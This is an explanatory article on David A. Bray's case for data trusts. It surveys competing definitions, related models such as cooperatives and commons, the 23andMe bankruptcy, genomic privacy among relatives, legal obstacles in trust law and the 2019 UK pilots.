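# David A. Bray's case for data trusts and people-centered data governance

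## David Bray, the People-Centered Internet and the meaning of "data trust"

David A. Bray is an American technology-policy adviser who argues that people and communities need institutions that give them a say over data about themselves, especially as artificial intelligence does more of the analysis. One such institution is the data trust, in which independent trustees manage data, or rights over data, for the people or groups it comes from. In *We can increase public participation in data and avoid surveillance states*, Bray (2020) proposed data trusts as a way to get the information that regions needed to recover from COVID-19 without building a surveillance system.

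Bray's background is in government information technology. He headed IT for the bioterrorism program at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the 2001 attacks, and later became chief information officer of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator. In 2017 he left to become executive director of the People-Centered Internet coalition, according to the coalition's *Dr. David Bray Joining the People Centered Internet as Executive Director* (2017). He stayed until the start of 2020. He then became the first director of the GeoTech Center at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and directed its GeoTech Commission, according to a biographical note in *Vint Cerf COVID-19 highlights how we need better internet access everywhere*. By April 2025 he was distinguished chair of the accelerator at the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, according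 to JikGuard's *Vint Cerf on how today's leaders can thrive in tomorrow's AI-enabled internet* (2025). That September Bray (2025) submitted written testimony to the US House of Representatives.

Bray proposed data trusts while at the Atlantic Council, after he had left the coalition, so the proposal is his and not part of the coalition's program.

### What the coalition set out to do

Vint Cerf and Mei Lin Fung founded the People-Centered Internet in 2015. Cerf is one of the two designers of TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, and was for many years Google's "chief internet evangelist". Fung helped design an early customer-management system at the software company Oracle and later worked on health technology for the US Department of Defense.

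Their first concern was internet access. In 2018, Cerf told CENIC, which runs California's research network, that only half the world's population was online and that part of the coalition's interest was "helping to get more people online". The coalition worked with development organizations such as the World Bank on infrastructure, and after the storms of 2017 it joined a network of 81 health centers in Puerto Rico to rebuild their digital systems, as HuffPost reported from a joint interview with Cerf, Fung and Bray. In its statement of purpose, the coalition said it would collect data to help poor communities around the world change and cover their basic needs, but it did not address who should control that data once collected.

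Bray's job was to advocate, lend expertise and find community projects that could demonstrate a more people-centered internet, one built around people's needs and aspirations. He also spoke for the coalition in a call to action to the technology industry. In Constellation Research's *Internet Pioneers Vint Cerf, Wendy Hall and Tim Berners-Lee Issue Wake-Up Call*, he compared the moment to the years after the Second World War, when governments agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He wanted technology to put "people and communities first". The British computer scientist Wendy Hall, also named on the call, matters more to the history of data trusts than Cerf does.

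### Cerf on data and privacy

Cerf and Bray gave several interviews together, and because Cerf is much more famous, readers could easily attribute his authority to Bray's proposal. The fullest interview is CXOTalk's *Future of the Internet with Vint Cerf*, from 2019. Near the end, Cerf said he thinks people want "safety, security, some sense of privacy, stability, and agency in which to operate" from the societies they live in. By agency he meant having choices, being free to explore and being able to share what one has learned. He said the internet could serve or damage those ends, and people at every level, from the family to the United Nations, had to talk about how to cope. He said this was why the coalition existed.

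That statement expresses values but proposes no institution, and neither man mentioned data trusts in the interview. When the interviewer pressed him for remedies, Cerf talked about rules of the road, using the early motor car as an analogy, and about cooperation between states. Bray was more specific about data. He recalled asking people who had helped write the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, what counted as health data, and hearing that the courts would work it out over the next five to ten years. He thought this a poor way to settle the matter. He preferred demonstration projects, and the regional trial he proposed a year later reflects the same preference.

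On his own, Cerf has argued more strongly for individual control of data. Norton (2015), in *Internet Pioneer Vint Cerf Says Individuals Should Control Their Data*, reported him telling an audience at New York University: "It should be required that the users control this information that we accumulate." He added that people should be able to refuse a device that would force them to hand over information. He has been less enthusiastic about privacy itself. He once suggested that it "may actually be an anomaly" in human history, since people in small villages had little of it, though TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-Google evangelist Vint Cerf* notes that this wording is a reconstruction. He also told the International Science Council that convenience had led people to give up privacy.

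This is compatible with a data trust but does not amount to support for one. Cerf's remedy in 2015 was for each user to control their data or decline the product. Under a data trust, users hand that decision to a representative, on the theory that someone acting for many people can bargain where one person can only click "accept". Cerf did join the GeoTech Commission, and in July 2020 he and Bray discussed data use and privacy on the web show DisrupTV. The Atlantic Council's *COVID-19 highlights how we need better internet access everywhere* (2020) announced that discussion on the day Bray's data-trust essay came out, with Bray as its sole author.

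Hall's connection to the idea is much firmer. In her foreword to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), she recalls that she and Jérôme Pesenti, then head of an AI company, recommended data trusts to the British government in 2017. In April 2020, about three months before his essay, Bray moderated a public discussion between her and the British peer Tim Clement-Jones. According to the University of Southampton's *Why data trusts could help us better respond and rebuild from COVID-19 globally* (2020), they discussed what data trusts are, what the United States could learn from British work on them, and what a company such as Google or Apple would have to do to start one. Bray does not say in the essay where he got the idea, but the British discussion is the most likely source.

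### What a data trust is

Hall and Pesenti used the term loosely, for any institutional mechanism that lets organizations look after data in a trustworthy way. Others then tried to define it more precisely. In October 2018, the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that promotes wider access to data, adopted the working definition "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data" (ODI, *Defining a data trust*). Stewardship here means looking after data and, above all, deciding who may use it, on what conditions and to whose benefit.

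Eighteen months later, the ODI revised its definition. In *Data trusts in 2020*, Hardinges wrote that the first definition had only implied the feature that might set data trusts apart. The new definition, that a data trust provides "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data", drops "legal structure" and adds "fiduciary". The change fits his view that several legal forms, not only a trust in the strict legal sense, can carry a fiduciary duty.

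Suppose a grandmother leaves $20,000 for a six-year-old girl and names the girl's uncle to manage it until she turns eighteen. The uncle is the trustee, who controls the money, and the girl is the beneficiary, for whose good it is held. She has no say in how he invests it, but he has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put her interests ahead of his own. He may not lend the money to his own struggling business, even if he means to pay it back, and if he does, a court can hold him liable. In a data trust, the trustee manages data or legal rights over it, such as the GDPR's rights to obtain a copy of one's data or have it erased. The trustee uses those rights to negotiate with companies, public bodies and researchers.

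The Ada Lovelace Institute points out two flaws in the analogy. The $20,000 has its full value from the first day, whereas one person's data rights give very little leverage until a trustee holds the rights of thousands of people. And a child usually cannot move her inheritance to a different trustee, while proponents of data trusts want members to be able to move their rights between trusts fairly easily.

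The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, requires more of a data trust than the ODI does. Its *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) defines a data trust as an arrangement in which the people or groups who produce data pool it, or their rights over it, to negotiate terms collectively with those who want to use it. Independent trustees with fiduciary duties oversee the arrangement, and a framework of technical, legal and policy measures must make the data easier to use and guard against misuse. GPAI's researchers surveyed 45 people who run data trusts or similar projects or work on related questions, and 82% agreed with the definition. The sample was small and sympathetic to the idea. The survey also found that the trustee's role, which is what makes the arrangement a trust, was the hardest part for existing projects to put into practice.

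These definitions differ on who the beneficiaries are. In its 2018 account, the ODI included the researchers and developers who get access to the data, along with people who gain from what they make. In the kind of trust the Ada Lovelace Institute examines, only the individuals the data describes are beneficiaries. GPAI likewise wants trustees to act for the members who pooled their data. Under the ODI's definition, a trustee could fulfil its duty while approving a project that helps scientists but does nothing in particular for the patients whose records they study. Under the other two, the trustee would need to show how the project serves the patients' interests, or at least the purposes they signed up to. Bray's stated aim of public participation fits these two definitions better.

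### Trusts, cooperatives, commons and contracts

A data trust is closely related to the data cooperative, which its members own and run; the data commons, a body of data open to a whole community of users; and the ordinary contract under which organizations share data. They differ in who decides, who owes duties to whom, and who can leave. The comparison below follows the Ada Lovelace Institute's, which does not cover leaving a contract, so that part is based on general legal practice.

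| | Who decides how the data is used | Who owes duties to whom | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, within the purposes in the founding document | Trustees owe a fiduciary duty to the beneficiaries | Beneficiaries, who ideally can move their rights to another trust |
| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each | Those who run it must act in the members' collective interest | Members, who take their data with them |
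| Data commons | The users together, mostly through custom and agreed rules | Users owe one another whatever those rules require; there is no trustee | Anyone can stop taking part, but the data stays |
| Data-sharing contract | The organizations that sign it | The signatories owe one another what the contract says | Signatories, on the contract's terms; the people in the data never joined |

Real cases are more complicated. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, lets ride-hailing drivers record their own work data, pools it, sells the resulting insights to city agencies and promises the drivers a dividend. The drivers own the enterprise, so formally they make the decisions. But drivers in one city also compete for the same passengers, as the Ada Lovelace Institute observes, and what helps the members as a group may not help each of them. A trustee acting for the same drivers would face the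 same problem. Salus Coop, a health-data cooperative in Barcelona, makes leaving unusually easy because members can cut off access to their data, or set new terms for it, at any time. OpenStreetMap, a map built by volunteers, is closer to a commons, since contributions stay in the map after a contributor stops taking part.

A trust differs less from a carefully drafted contract than the table suggests, because organizations can write strict duties into a contract and appoint an independent steward to enforce them. Trust law adds a court with long-standing powers to supervise trustees. It also reverses the burden of proof, so if beneficiaries complain, the trustee has to show that she acted with undivided loyalty. HiLo, which pools data from around 3,500 ships to produce safety analyses for the maritime industry, resembles a data trust in that shipowners let it make decisions about their data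 for the benefit of all. But Hardinges suggests that such arrangements tend to lack the fiduciary duty of a data trust. UK Biobank, which looks after genetic data and samples from about half a million people, comes much closer to a data trust because its directors have the legal duties of charity trustees.

### A name for any data sharing

At the GeoTech Center these distinctions largely disappeared. *Digital crossroads* (Prado, 2020), a recap of an August 2020 panel that Bray co-moderated, introduced "data trusts (also known as data commons or data cooperatives)". By the tests above those are three different arrangements, and a person deciding whether to hand over her medical records would want to know which one she was joining. The recap also described a fiduciary responsibility to both shareholders and the owners and producers of the data. This is a more serious mistake than the loose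 naming, because a fiduciary duty requires undivided loyalty, and a trustee who also answers to shareholders has the conflict that the duty exists to prevent.

Those are Prado's words. Bray did not define the term in his July essay. He grouped data trusts with "other contractual agreements" as frameworks for access to data, and mentioned no trustee, beneficiary or fiduciary duty.

The August panel included a company from each side of the argument over the name. One speaker came from Truata, an analytics firm under a trust deed that separates governance from profit. Hardinges had listed it a few months earlier as a possible example of a genuine data trust. Another speaker ran Sightline Innovation, whose "Data Trust" was a software platform for securing and monetizing data. Hardinges had cited it as an example of a company using the term to promote its own technology. Hardinges also reported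 complaints that "data trust" had become a "marketing tool" and that some who used it were "trusts-washing", though he thought the field was too young for anyone to draw clear boundaries.

He was blunter in ITPro's *What are data trusts and how do they work?*, where he complained that some organizations used the term for "any data sharing approach", which made it less useful. Because the term has no accepted legal definition, a firm can announce a data trust without appointing anyone who owes its customers a duty. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts* attributes the loose usage to well-financed interests that want as much data sharing as possible and have shaped the public discussion. Hall, who had helped spread the loose sense, became similarly cautious after Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, ran into controversy over its plans for Toronto's waterfront, which included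 a data trust for information collected there. She wrote that calling something a trust is not sufficient.

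## Why Bray says open societies need data trusts

Bray made his case for data trusts across a conference talk in October 2019, the July 2020 essay and a podcast interview that August. He never laid it out as a formal argument, so the four premises below and their numbering are a reconstruction.

1. Societies need to pool data, and AI will do more and more of the analysis.
2. Without deliberate choices, control of that data passes to states or to companies.
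3. Either outcome ends an open society.
4. An institution answerable to data providers, meaning the people and organizations whose data goes in, lets a society pool data while people keep a say.

If all four hold, open societies have good reason to build institutions of this kind, and a data trust is one candidate.

Premises 2 and 3 come from the talk. In the Atlantic Council's *Reaching consensus on the future of data*, Bray warns that without intentional measures open societies could turn into surveillance states, in which governments watch everyone, or into surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit by collecting data on people's behavior to predict or influence it. His remedy at that point was for individuals to keep ownership of their data and make informed decisions about its use, and the summary doesn't mention an institution to help them do so.

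The Atlantic Council's *Crisis innovation through data trusts* (August 2020) summarizes Bray's interview with Jeff Saviano of Ernst & Young. According to the Council's summary, COVID-19 had shown that survival would depend on understanding data quickly, AI would be key to doing so, and data trusts were a potential solution to the danger that came with it. Bray himself said that companies and countries that want to succeed in the next decade must find a way to "do data with people, not to people".

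That sentence appeals to self-interest rather than to anyone's rights. It is also a prediction, and the big internet platforms are a counterexample, since they have done very well by collecting data first and asking permission later. Bray was also cautious about the remedy, writing in the July essay only that data trusts "could be the most effective way" to fill the gap. The episode description in Better Innovation's *COVID-19 & Crisis Innovation* (2020) mentions "new trust and cooperative models", so he may not have thought trusts were the only answer.

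### The need to pool data

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (Henderson and Prewitt, 2023) gives the example of breast cancer, which is rarely dangerous when doctors find it early. Mammograms miss about one case in five. Image-recognition models ought to help, but the largest available datasets hold only 3 to 5 million images, while hospitals and laboratories around the world hold billions. These institutions don't share their images because they have found no way to pool them without compromising patients' privacy.

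The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes further in *The Public Trust in Data*, where he says it is unclear whether society suffers more from the misuse of personal data or from the failure to use it for public goods. Failing to use it hurts poorer people most, because wealthier people can pay for alternatives to bad public services.

### Whether privacy law would be enough

According to the Atlantic Council's *A people-centered approach to AI and big data* (2020), Bray argued in a November 2019 podcast that the dangers already emerging would get worse unless people acted deliberately. The obvious objection to premise 2 is that privacy law could protect people without a new institution.

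The bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe in March 2025 is a good test of this. More than 80% of its roughly 13 million customers had chosen to take part in its medical research, according to *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri). TTAM Research Institute, a new non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, bought the company. California, New York, Texas and other states opposed the sale. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that several argued their laws forbade selling genetic data without customers' consent, but the judge overruled them.

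According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs*, more than 30 states objected to the sale on privacy grounds, and the US Bankruptcy Court found that the transfer did not need customers' affirmative consent. The court also rejected recommendations from the privacy ombudsman. The recommendations it considered included opt-in consent and a fiduciary duty, which is the legal duty at the center of a data trust.

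Customers still got a good deal of protection. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026) lists the terms of the sale, including stronger data security, an advisory board, continued rights to delete one's data and a promise to obey comprehensive privacy laws without exception. But nobody with a duty to the customers could refuse the sale on their behalf, and a customer who disliked the buyer could do little more than delete her own record.

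A better law could change this. Cohen (2025), in *23andMe's Bankruptcy Raises Concerns About Privacy*, argues that Americans need updated federal laws or a comprehensive privacy law to have adequate control of their data. Passing one would be a deliberate choice, so the objection is consistent with premise 2, but it could undermine the step from that premise to data trusts.

The best reply is that data trusts and legal rights work together. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, says that data trusts, cooperatives and unions build on individual data rights. Trustees need legal rights to bargain with, and they can provide the time and knowledge that people need to use those rights. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, add that AI companies have the political capital to resist regulation,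 and that governments find it hard to coordinate rules across borders. These are reasons to doubt that law will be enough, but they don't prove that it won't be.

### Whether either outcome ends an open society

Premise 3 is too strong. Companies have had enormous amounts of behavioral data for two decades in countries that still hold free elections. Huq reviews the main criticisms of the personal-data economy and finds the ones about privacy, exploitation and inequality hard to dismiss. He sees "some force" in the worries about democratic backsliding and state domination, but notes that parts of the wider critique rest on uncertain evidence.

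Bray can justify looking for an alternative without the stronger claim, as long as control by states or companies seriously damages an open society. The two dangers also overlap more than his wording suggests, because personal data circulates among brokers, advertisers, political campaigns and foreign states.

### Three meanings of agency over data

Premise 4 depends on what it means for people to "keep a say". It could mean that each person owns her data and may sell it, license it or deny others access to it. It could mean that she consents to each use, whoever owns the data. Or it could mean that she takes part in a collective decision, which binds her even when it goes against her.

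Bray appeals to ownership, consent and collective decision. In his October 2019 talk, he relies on ownership, and his phrase "informed decisions" is close to consent. In the July essay, he promises that independent assessors will check whether "data ownership standards" are met, but the essay's title is about public participation, and it ends with the choices people make "both as individuals and as communities". His phrase "with people, not to people" could mean either consent or collective decision.

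Attempts to let people own and sell their data have a poor record. Huq traces the idea to 1996, when Kenneth Laudon proposed a national market in which people would sell their personal information through banks. Several companies later tried something similar and failed, partly because others were already capturing and selling the same data without paying for it. One person's record is also worth little because such records are plentiful. Even Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who want companies to pay for data as labor, conceded that most people would earn only a few hundred dollars a year.

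AlgorithmWatch's *Data Trusts* questions whether people asked for consent know enough to weigh their options, and whether they would want to spend their time doing so. Better software might ease these practical problems. A harder problem is that one person's data can also be about someone else.

### The sister's genome and the brother's refusal

Suppose a woman gives her genome to a data trust for medical research, but her brother refuses to give his. The trust can still work out a good deal about him from her genome.

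At each site in the genome a person has two copies of the DNA, one from each parent. The chance that the brother inherited the same two copies as his sister is one in four. The chance that he shares exactly one is one in two, and the chance that he shares neither is one in four. Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *My sister's keeper?*, used these odds to estimate one sibling's DNA from the other's. If the sister has two copies of a variant whose frequency in the population is $q$, the chance that her brother also has two is

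$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{q}{2} + \frac{q^2}{4}.$$

For a variant with a frequency of 1%, this comes to about 25.5%. For a stranger, the chance is $q^2$, or one in 10,000. If two copies cause a disease, the sister's record raises the estimate of her brother's risk from negligible to roughly one in four.

Cassa and colleagues also tested the method on data from 30 families, each consisting of two parents and a child. At about 65% of the sites, the child had two copies of the common version and the rarer version had a frequency of at most 20%. The researchers inferred a hypothetical sibling's DNA at these sites with 91.9% accuracy. Most people have two copies of the common version there, so a guess would often be right without any relative's data. Exposing the brother's rare variants would put him at greater risk. The researchers checked their inferences against what the parents' DNA made most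 likely, not against real siblings' DNA.

Individual ownership cannot settle the dispute, because the sister owns her genome and the brother owns his, but the same facts are in both. His refusal to share them protects very little if she can share them anyway, and if he can stop her, she doesn't fully own her genome. As Henderson and Prewitt write, "if anyone has absolute control over 'their own' data, no one does." Asking for consent to each use doesn't solve the problem either. If only her consent counts, he is exposed, and if every close relative must agree, one cousin could block a cancer study.

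*Do patients and research subjects have a right* argues that relatives' interests are real but don't justify withholding a person's raw genomic data from that person, since any harm would depend on what she or others did with it later. This is a persuasive case for giving the sister her own data, but a much less persuasive one for letting her share it with a third party over her brother's objection, because sharing is one of those later acts. *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* discusses Parker and Lucassen's proposal to treat genetic information as a family's "joint account". This would give the brother access to results that matter to his health, but it doesn't settle what a trust should do when he wants outsiders kept away.

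A collective decision could put conditions on the use of her data rather than side entirely with her or the brother. The trust might accept her genome, forbid anyone to draw conclusions about named relatives, and refuse access to insurers. It could also give the brother a hearing. *DNA For Sale* (2025) points out that family members in the 23andMe case had no formal way to challenge future uses. Technology can help with the conditions, and *On genomics, kin, and privacy* (Telenti, Ayday and colleagues, 2014) describes methods that let researchers see only the part of a genome they need.

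If the trustee has a duty only to those who contributed data, it owes the brother nothing. To include him, the founding document would have to count relatives among the beneficiaries or give them a right to object. The decision might still go against him, but he would have taken part in it. So for "with people" to include him, Bray needs the collective meaning of agency, which fits poorly with his talk of ownership.

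### Who would shape the trusts

In his 2019 essay *Reclaiming data trusts*, which the Global Solutions Initiative also carries, Sean McDonald objects to premise 4 on the grounds that a trust can be "democratic, autocratic or plutocratic". People have long used trusts to build monopolies and shelter dynastic wealth from tax. The well-financed interests he blames for loose use of the term "data trust" could also shape the trusts themselves.

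Recent events gave him reason for this view. Hall and Pesenti's 2017 report was about growing the AI industry, which needed data. It came out around the time of a public backlash against a National Health Service trust for sharing data with Google's DeepMind. McDonald also noticed that projects pooling data for open-ended purposes were moving faster than those meant to advance a cause.

Bray's essay is open to the same suspicion, because it starts from a shortage of data and proposes trusts to fix it. An institution whose job is to increase the supply of data will find it hard to refuse requests for it.

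McDonald himself offers the best reply. He favors "civic data trusts", whose founders must state the purpose, the beneficiaries and how decisions will be made. This defends premise 4, but only for trusts that set those terms before they receive data, and Bray's essay left the terms for later.

### Two public alternatives

Huq doubts that private data trusts are feasible and proposes that American states and cities create public ones. He borrows from an old common-law doctrine under which the state holds fisheries and navigable waters in trust for everyone. A city would legally own its residents' location data, and perhaps later other personal data, on the public's behalf. The companies that collect the data would still store it, so that officials could not browse it. The city could charge companies for using the data and spend the money on residents. It could forbid some uses, such as training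 facial-recognition systems on residents' photographs, and require others, such as tracking contagious disease. If the city favored a few firms, a state attorney general or a private party could sue it.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust over the data that companies use to train AI models. They argue that one person who withholds her data has no bargaining power, because a model will perform just as well without it. The trust would collect text and images from the internet, license them to commercial developers and take a share of the revenue. Some of that money could go to artists or others whose work the models draw on.

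The trust would also need to check that developers used only its data. Chan and colleagues suggest re-running selected parts of the training and planting secret input-and-answer pairs in the data, which a model trained on it would reproduce. They admit it is unclear whether any planting method would meet all their requirements. They also expect the trust to lose bargaining power if developers can train on text written by other models.

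Both designs handle the brother's case better than a voluntary trust does. In Huq's, he is a beneficiary because he lives in the city, whether or not he signed up. A brother in another state would be left out. Chan and colleagues' trust would act for the whole national public. But under both designs, people lose the right to stay out of the trust. Chan and colleagues consider a law that would transfer users' data from technology companies to the trust without asking each user.

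Bray fears a surveillance state. Huq relies on private custody of data and the courts to prevent one. Chan and colleagues want a trust as independent as a central bank, with its own income from royalties, because they think a government could press it to release data for an intelligence agency's model. Huq's safeguard seems stronger, since officials can't quietly misuse data they don't hold. Bray's voluntary version gives individuals more choice, but it represents only those who join.

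### Data unions and collectives since 2025

Recent writing has strengthened premise 2, at least for companies. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI makes it cheaper to extract value from information, so more of the value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. Making data public doesn't solve this, because the richest firms can do the most with public data too. Vincent and colleagues want trusted intermediaries to hold data for large groups and negotiate its use. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how far the shift has gone.

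*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) also starts from unequal bargaining power. It proposes "dynamic data unions", which people outside any established group would form around the data that a particular AI task requires. A data union differs from a cooperative mainly in its aim. *Data Cooperatives* (2025) explains that a union exists to win better terms from outsiders, while a cooperative exists so that its members can govern the data among themselves. In Project Liberty's *What is a data co-op?*, Mei Lin Fung, co-founder of the People-Centered Internet, calls cooperatives "an idea whose time has come".

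Premise 4 has gained much less support. Henderson and Prewitt reported in 2023 that data coalitions had struggled to gain momentum without government support. Vincent and colleagues say people might hesitate to organize because competition authorities could treat collective bargaining over data as a cartel. They want regulators to state that such bargaining is lawful.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, is more hopeful about 2026. It points to the First International Data Union, whose founders want members to keep control of their conversations with chatbots. But it also describes a "cold start" problem, where people gain little by joining until many others have joined. Negotiating for millions of members could cost a lot, and if few of them take part, the union's goals may drift from theirs.

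## How a data trust would work and the problems it faces

Bray's July 2020 essay is closer to a project pitch than to a design. He proposes a "Data Trust for Good" for a single unnamed region. It would tell people in the region where they could safely go back to work, whether buildings had been cleaned, whether employers had effective safety measures, and where public transport was running. The Atlantic Council would work on it with partners in industry and government.

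Bray gives the partners three tasks. They would first write rules for access to the data, including ethical standards for the companies, agencies and researchers that use it. These rules would have a normal mode, used while the recovery kept improving, and an emergency mode for circumstances that call for "special cooperation and data access" among public and private institutions. The partners would then measure whether access to the data was helping the region recover and whether users were following the rules, with professional auditors helping to set the standards. Finally, they would educate institutions and the public about the benefits and risks.

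### Following one transit agency's data

Suppose the region's transit agency has fare-card records, passenger counts and cleaning logs. The operator of a warehouse outside the city wants to know whether its 400 morning-shift workers can travel to work safely.

The agency supplies the data, although the fare-card records are about its riders. The warehouse applies for access, and in an ordinary data trust the trustees would check the request against the trust's purpose. If they approved it, the warehouse would need only a summary, for example that the 6:10 bus carries 14 passengers on average, has 40 seats and is cleaned every night. It would not need anyone's travel history. Auditors would later check whether the warehouse had used the figures only to plan its shifts and whether the figures had helped.

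Much of this is guesswork, because Bray doesn't say who would appoint the trustees or whether the "regional information" he promises users would be raw records or summaries. He offers the Atlantic Council's help to "develop, implement, and assess" the trusts, so the Council would be helping to judge its own work. Outside auditors would reduce that problem if the Council neither chose nor paid them. The three tasks only require someone to educate the riders, who have no part in any decision. That is a serious omission, since Bray promises more public participation in the essay's title.

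The emergency mode is even less clear. Suppose three warehouse workers fall ill, and the health department asks for the fare-card records of everyone who shared a bus with them. In normal mode the trustees would probably refuse. The emergency mode presumably exists for such requests, but Bray doesn't say who could declare an emergency, what extra data it would make available, or when it would end. If the health department could declare one, it could lift the limits on its own access. Bray wants to avoid a surveillance state, so his design most needs detail here. A short time limit that only the trustees could extend would help.

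Bray also says that a data trust could supply data for training AI while ensuring that personal and proprietary data is protected and "deleted after a certain point". He doesn't say when that point would come. The trust could easily delete the agency's records from its own storage, but that wouldn't remove their influence on a model already trained on them to predict crowding. Removing that influence takes machine unlearning, which is much harder. If the records were deleted early, the auditors also couldn't recheck a crowding estimate based on them.

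The Atlantic Council's August and October 2020 articles on data trusts don't report that the regional trust had opened or that the partners had picked a region.

### What Bray's colleagues added

George Zarkadakis, a GeoTech Center fellow who worked for the consultancy Willis Towers Watson, co-moderated the August 2020 panel with Bray. In Prado's recap, Zarkadakis argues that data trusts separate data collection from data processing. The transit agency would still collect fare records, but a body responsible to the data's owners would decide who could analyze the records. The Atlantic Council's notice for the event said that data trusts are "accountable to the data providers" and can negotiate access for the benefit of society and the economy. It didn't say what a trustee should do if riders opposed a use that would benefit society.

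Michael Ingrassia of Truata told the panel that data is "both an asset and a contingent liability", meaning it can lead to a large bill if something goes wrong. A data trust needs a lot of data to be useful, but a thief could learn more about where a rider lives, works and worships from each extra month of fare records, so the trust would have to spend more on protecting the records. The panel recommended keeping the data decentralized from the moment of collection, giving access only to parties the trust has good reason to rely on, and starting with a nonprofit pilot, though a nonprofit would still have to pay for security.

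The panel also asked whether people could withdraw their data. If riders could, a study that followed them for several years might lose many of its subjects, but without that option they would give up much of their control when they joined.

Zarkadakis (2020), in *How data trusts can democratize the AI economy and accelerate innovation*, gives the public a much larger role than Bray does. Citizens could elect the trustees, audit their performance, and vote on the trust's constitution and policies. In the transit example, riders would elect the trustees who answer the warehouse. But Zarkadakis also wants "Minimal Viable Coalitions" of data users and data providers to set up the trusts, so companies that want the data could help write the rules before any riders voted.

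Bray's main example is Toronto, where he thinks a trust run by citizens' representatives might have overcome the opposition to Sidewalk Labs. Sidewalk's plan already included a data trust, but GPAI suggests that local opposition was perhaps the main reason the project ended. The case therefore gives little support to data trusts in general, though it may support citizen control, which Sidewalk's plan lacked.

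### How much a data dividend would pay

Zarkadakis also thinks data trusts could pay their members dividends, which could help fund a universal basic income without higher taxes or borrowing. He points out that American Airlines used its loyalty program, which he calls "effectively a database", as collateral for a $4.7 billion government loan. Valuations of the program ranged from $18 billion to $30 billion.

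Zarkadakis doesn't say how many members the program had. If it had, say, 100 million, the valuation would come to between $180 and $300 per member. Members could collect that money only once, by selling the whole program. If a trust kept the program and earned 5% a year on its value, each member would get $9 to $15 a year before the trust's costs. With half as many members, each would get twice as much. A basic income of $1,000 a month is $12,000 a year, so even at $15 per program, a person would have to belong to 800 such programs to receive it.

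This estimate is also generous, because the valuation covers more than data. Airline loyalty programs make much of their money by selling miles to banks, which give them to credit-card customers as rewards. The miles have value because the airline will exchange them for seats. A trust that held only the membership data would have no seats to offer and no contracts with banks. Some data, such as the records of patients with a rare disease, is probably worth far more per person, but few people could live on the proceeds.

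Zarkadakis also suggests dividing ownership of a data trust into digital tokens that people could trade on regulated exchanges. If outsiders could buy the tokens, the trustees would have to satisfy investors as well as members.

### Whether a trust can hold data

Data trusts may also face a legal problem in the United States. In *Data Types, Data Doubts & Data Trusts*, Marinotti argues that American trust law doesn't allow for the general kind of data trust that proponents describe. A trust must have property for the trustee to hold. "Data" can mean information in general, personal information, a digital file, a trade secret or the output of an AI system, and each needs different rules. Marinotti thinks it may be premature to rely on data trusts until it is clear which of these can count as trust property. Legislators could settle this, but data trusts would then have to compete with other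 proposals that also need new laws.

A legal report for the ODI went further in 2019, concluding that data could not be the basis of a trust in any legal system that has trust law. Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, reply that a trust holds rights, so it doesn't matter whether data is property. For example, a lawyer who keeps clients' money in a bank account holds a right to payment from the bank on their behalf, rather than cash. Similarly, a trustee could hold people's legal rights over their data while a company stored the data.

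A trustee could gain real bargaining power from people's rights over their data, including the rights to copy and erase it and the GDPR's right to move it to another service. Suppose a trustee acts for 50,000 users of a fitness app, and the company starts selling their data to insurers. The trustee could move all of their data to a competitor that accepts the trust's terms, then demand that the company erase its copy.

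Delacroix and Lawrence want many data trusts with different policies, so that people can switch between them. A cautious person could join a trust that refuses most requests, while someone else could pick one that tries to make as much money as possible. Bray's essay describes a single regional trust, so a rider who disliked its policy would have no other trust to join.

But Delacroix and Lawrence concede that the GDPR, as it stood in 2019, did not let people hand these rights to a third party, so their plan also needed new legislation. Ben McFarlane, an Oxford law professor, also thinks data can be the subject of a trust, but in Oxford Law Blogs' *Data Trusts and Defining Property* he calls the transfer of GDPR rights to a trustee "a big 'if'". The rights are also limited. The right to move data covers only what a person has provided, actively or passively, and the right to erasure has several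 exceptions. A company has a month to answer a request for access, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence imagine automated requests that take milliseconds.

So their argument is a good answer to the claim that a trust can't hold data, but not to Marinotti's point that data trusts may need legislation. The need is greater in the United States, where people have fewer rights to put into a trust. Houser and Bagby write in *The Data Trust Solution to Data Sharing Problems* that federal law requires little of the big technology companies beyond keeping data reasonably secure, following their own privacy policies, and avoiding unfair or deceptive practices. Houser and Bagby propose building data trusts from bundles of contracts instead.

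This could suit the transit agency, which could give the trustee a contractual right of access to its database. McFarlane sees no difficulty, at least in English law, with holding such a right in trust. A trust this narrow might avoid Marinotti's objection, which concerns general data trusts. But the riders wouldn't sign the contract, so the founding document would have to name them as beneficiaries.

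### The 2019 pilots

The ODI ran three government-funded pilots in Britain between December 2018 and March 2019. They were feasibility studies, and none produced a working data trust. They also couldn't settle the argument about trust law, because the ODI says its data trusts "are not legal trusts".

The pilot in the London borough of Greenwich came closest to Bray's proposal. The ODI looked at data on parking spaces for coaches and electric cars, and at sensor data from the communal heating system of a council-owned housing block. Its researchers interviewed key people and held workshops with officials and potential data users, while Involve, a British organization that promotes public participation, worked with local citizens. The pilot led to recommendations on how to design a data trust for London.

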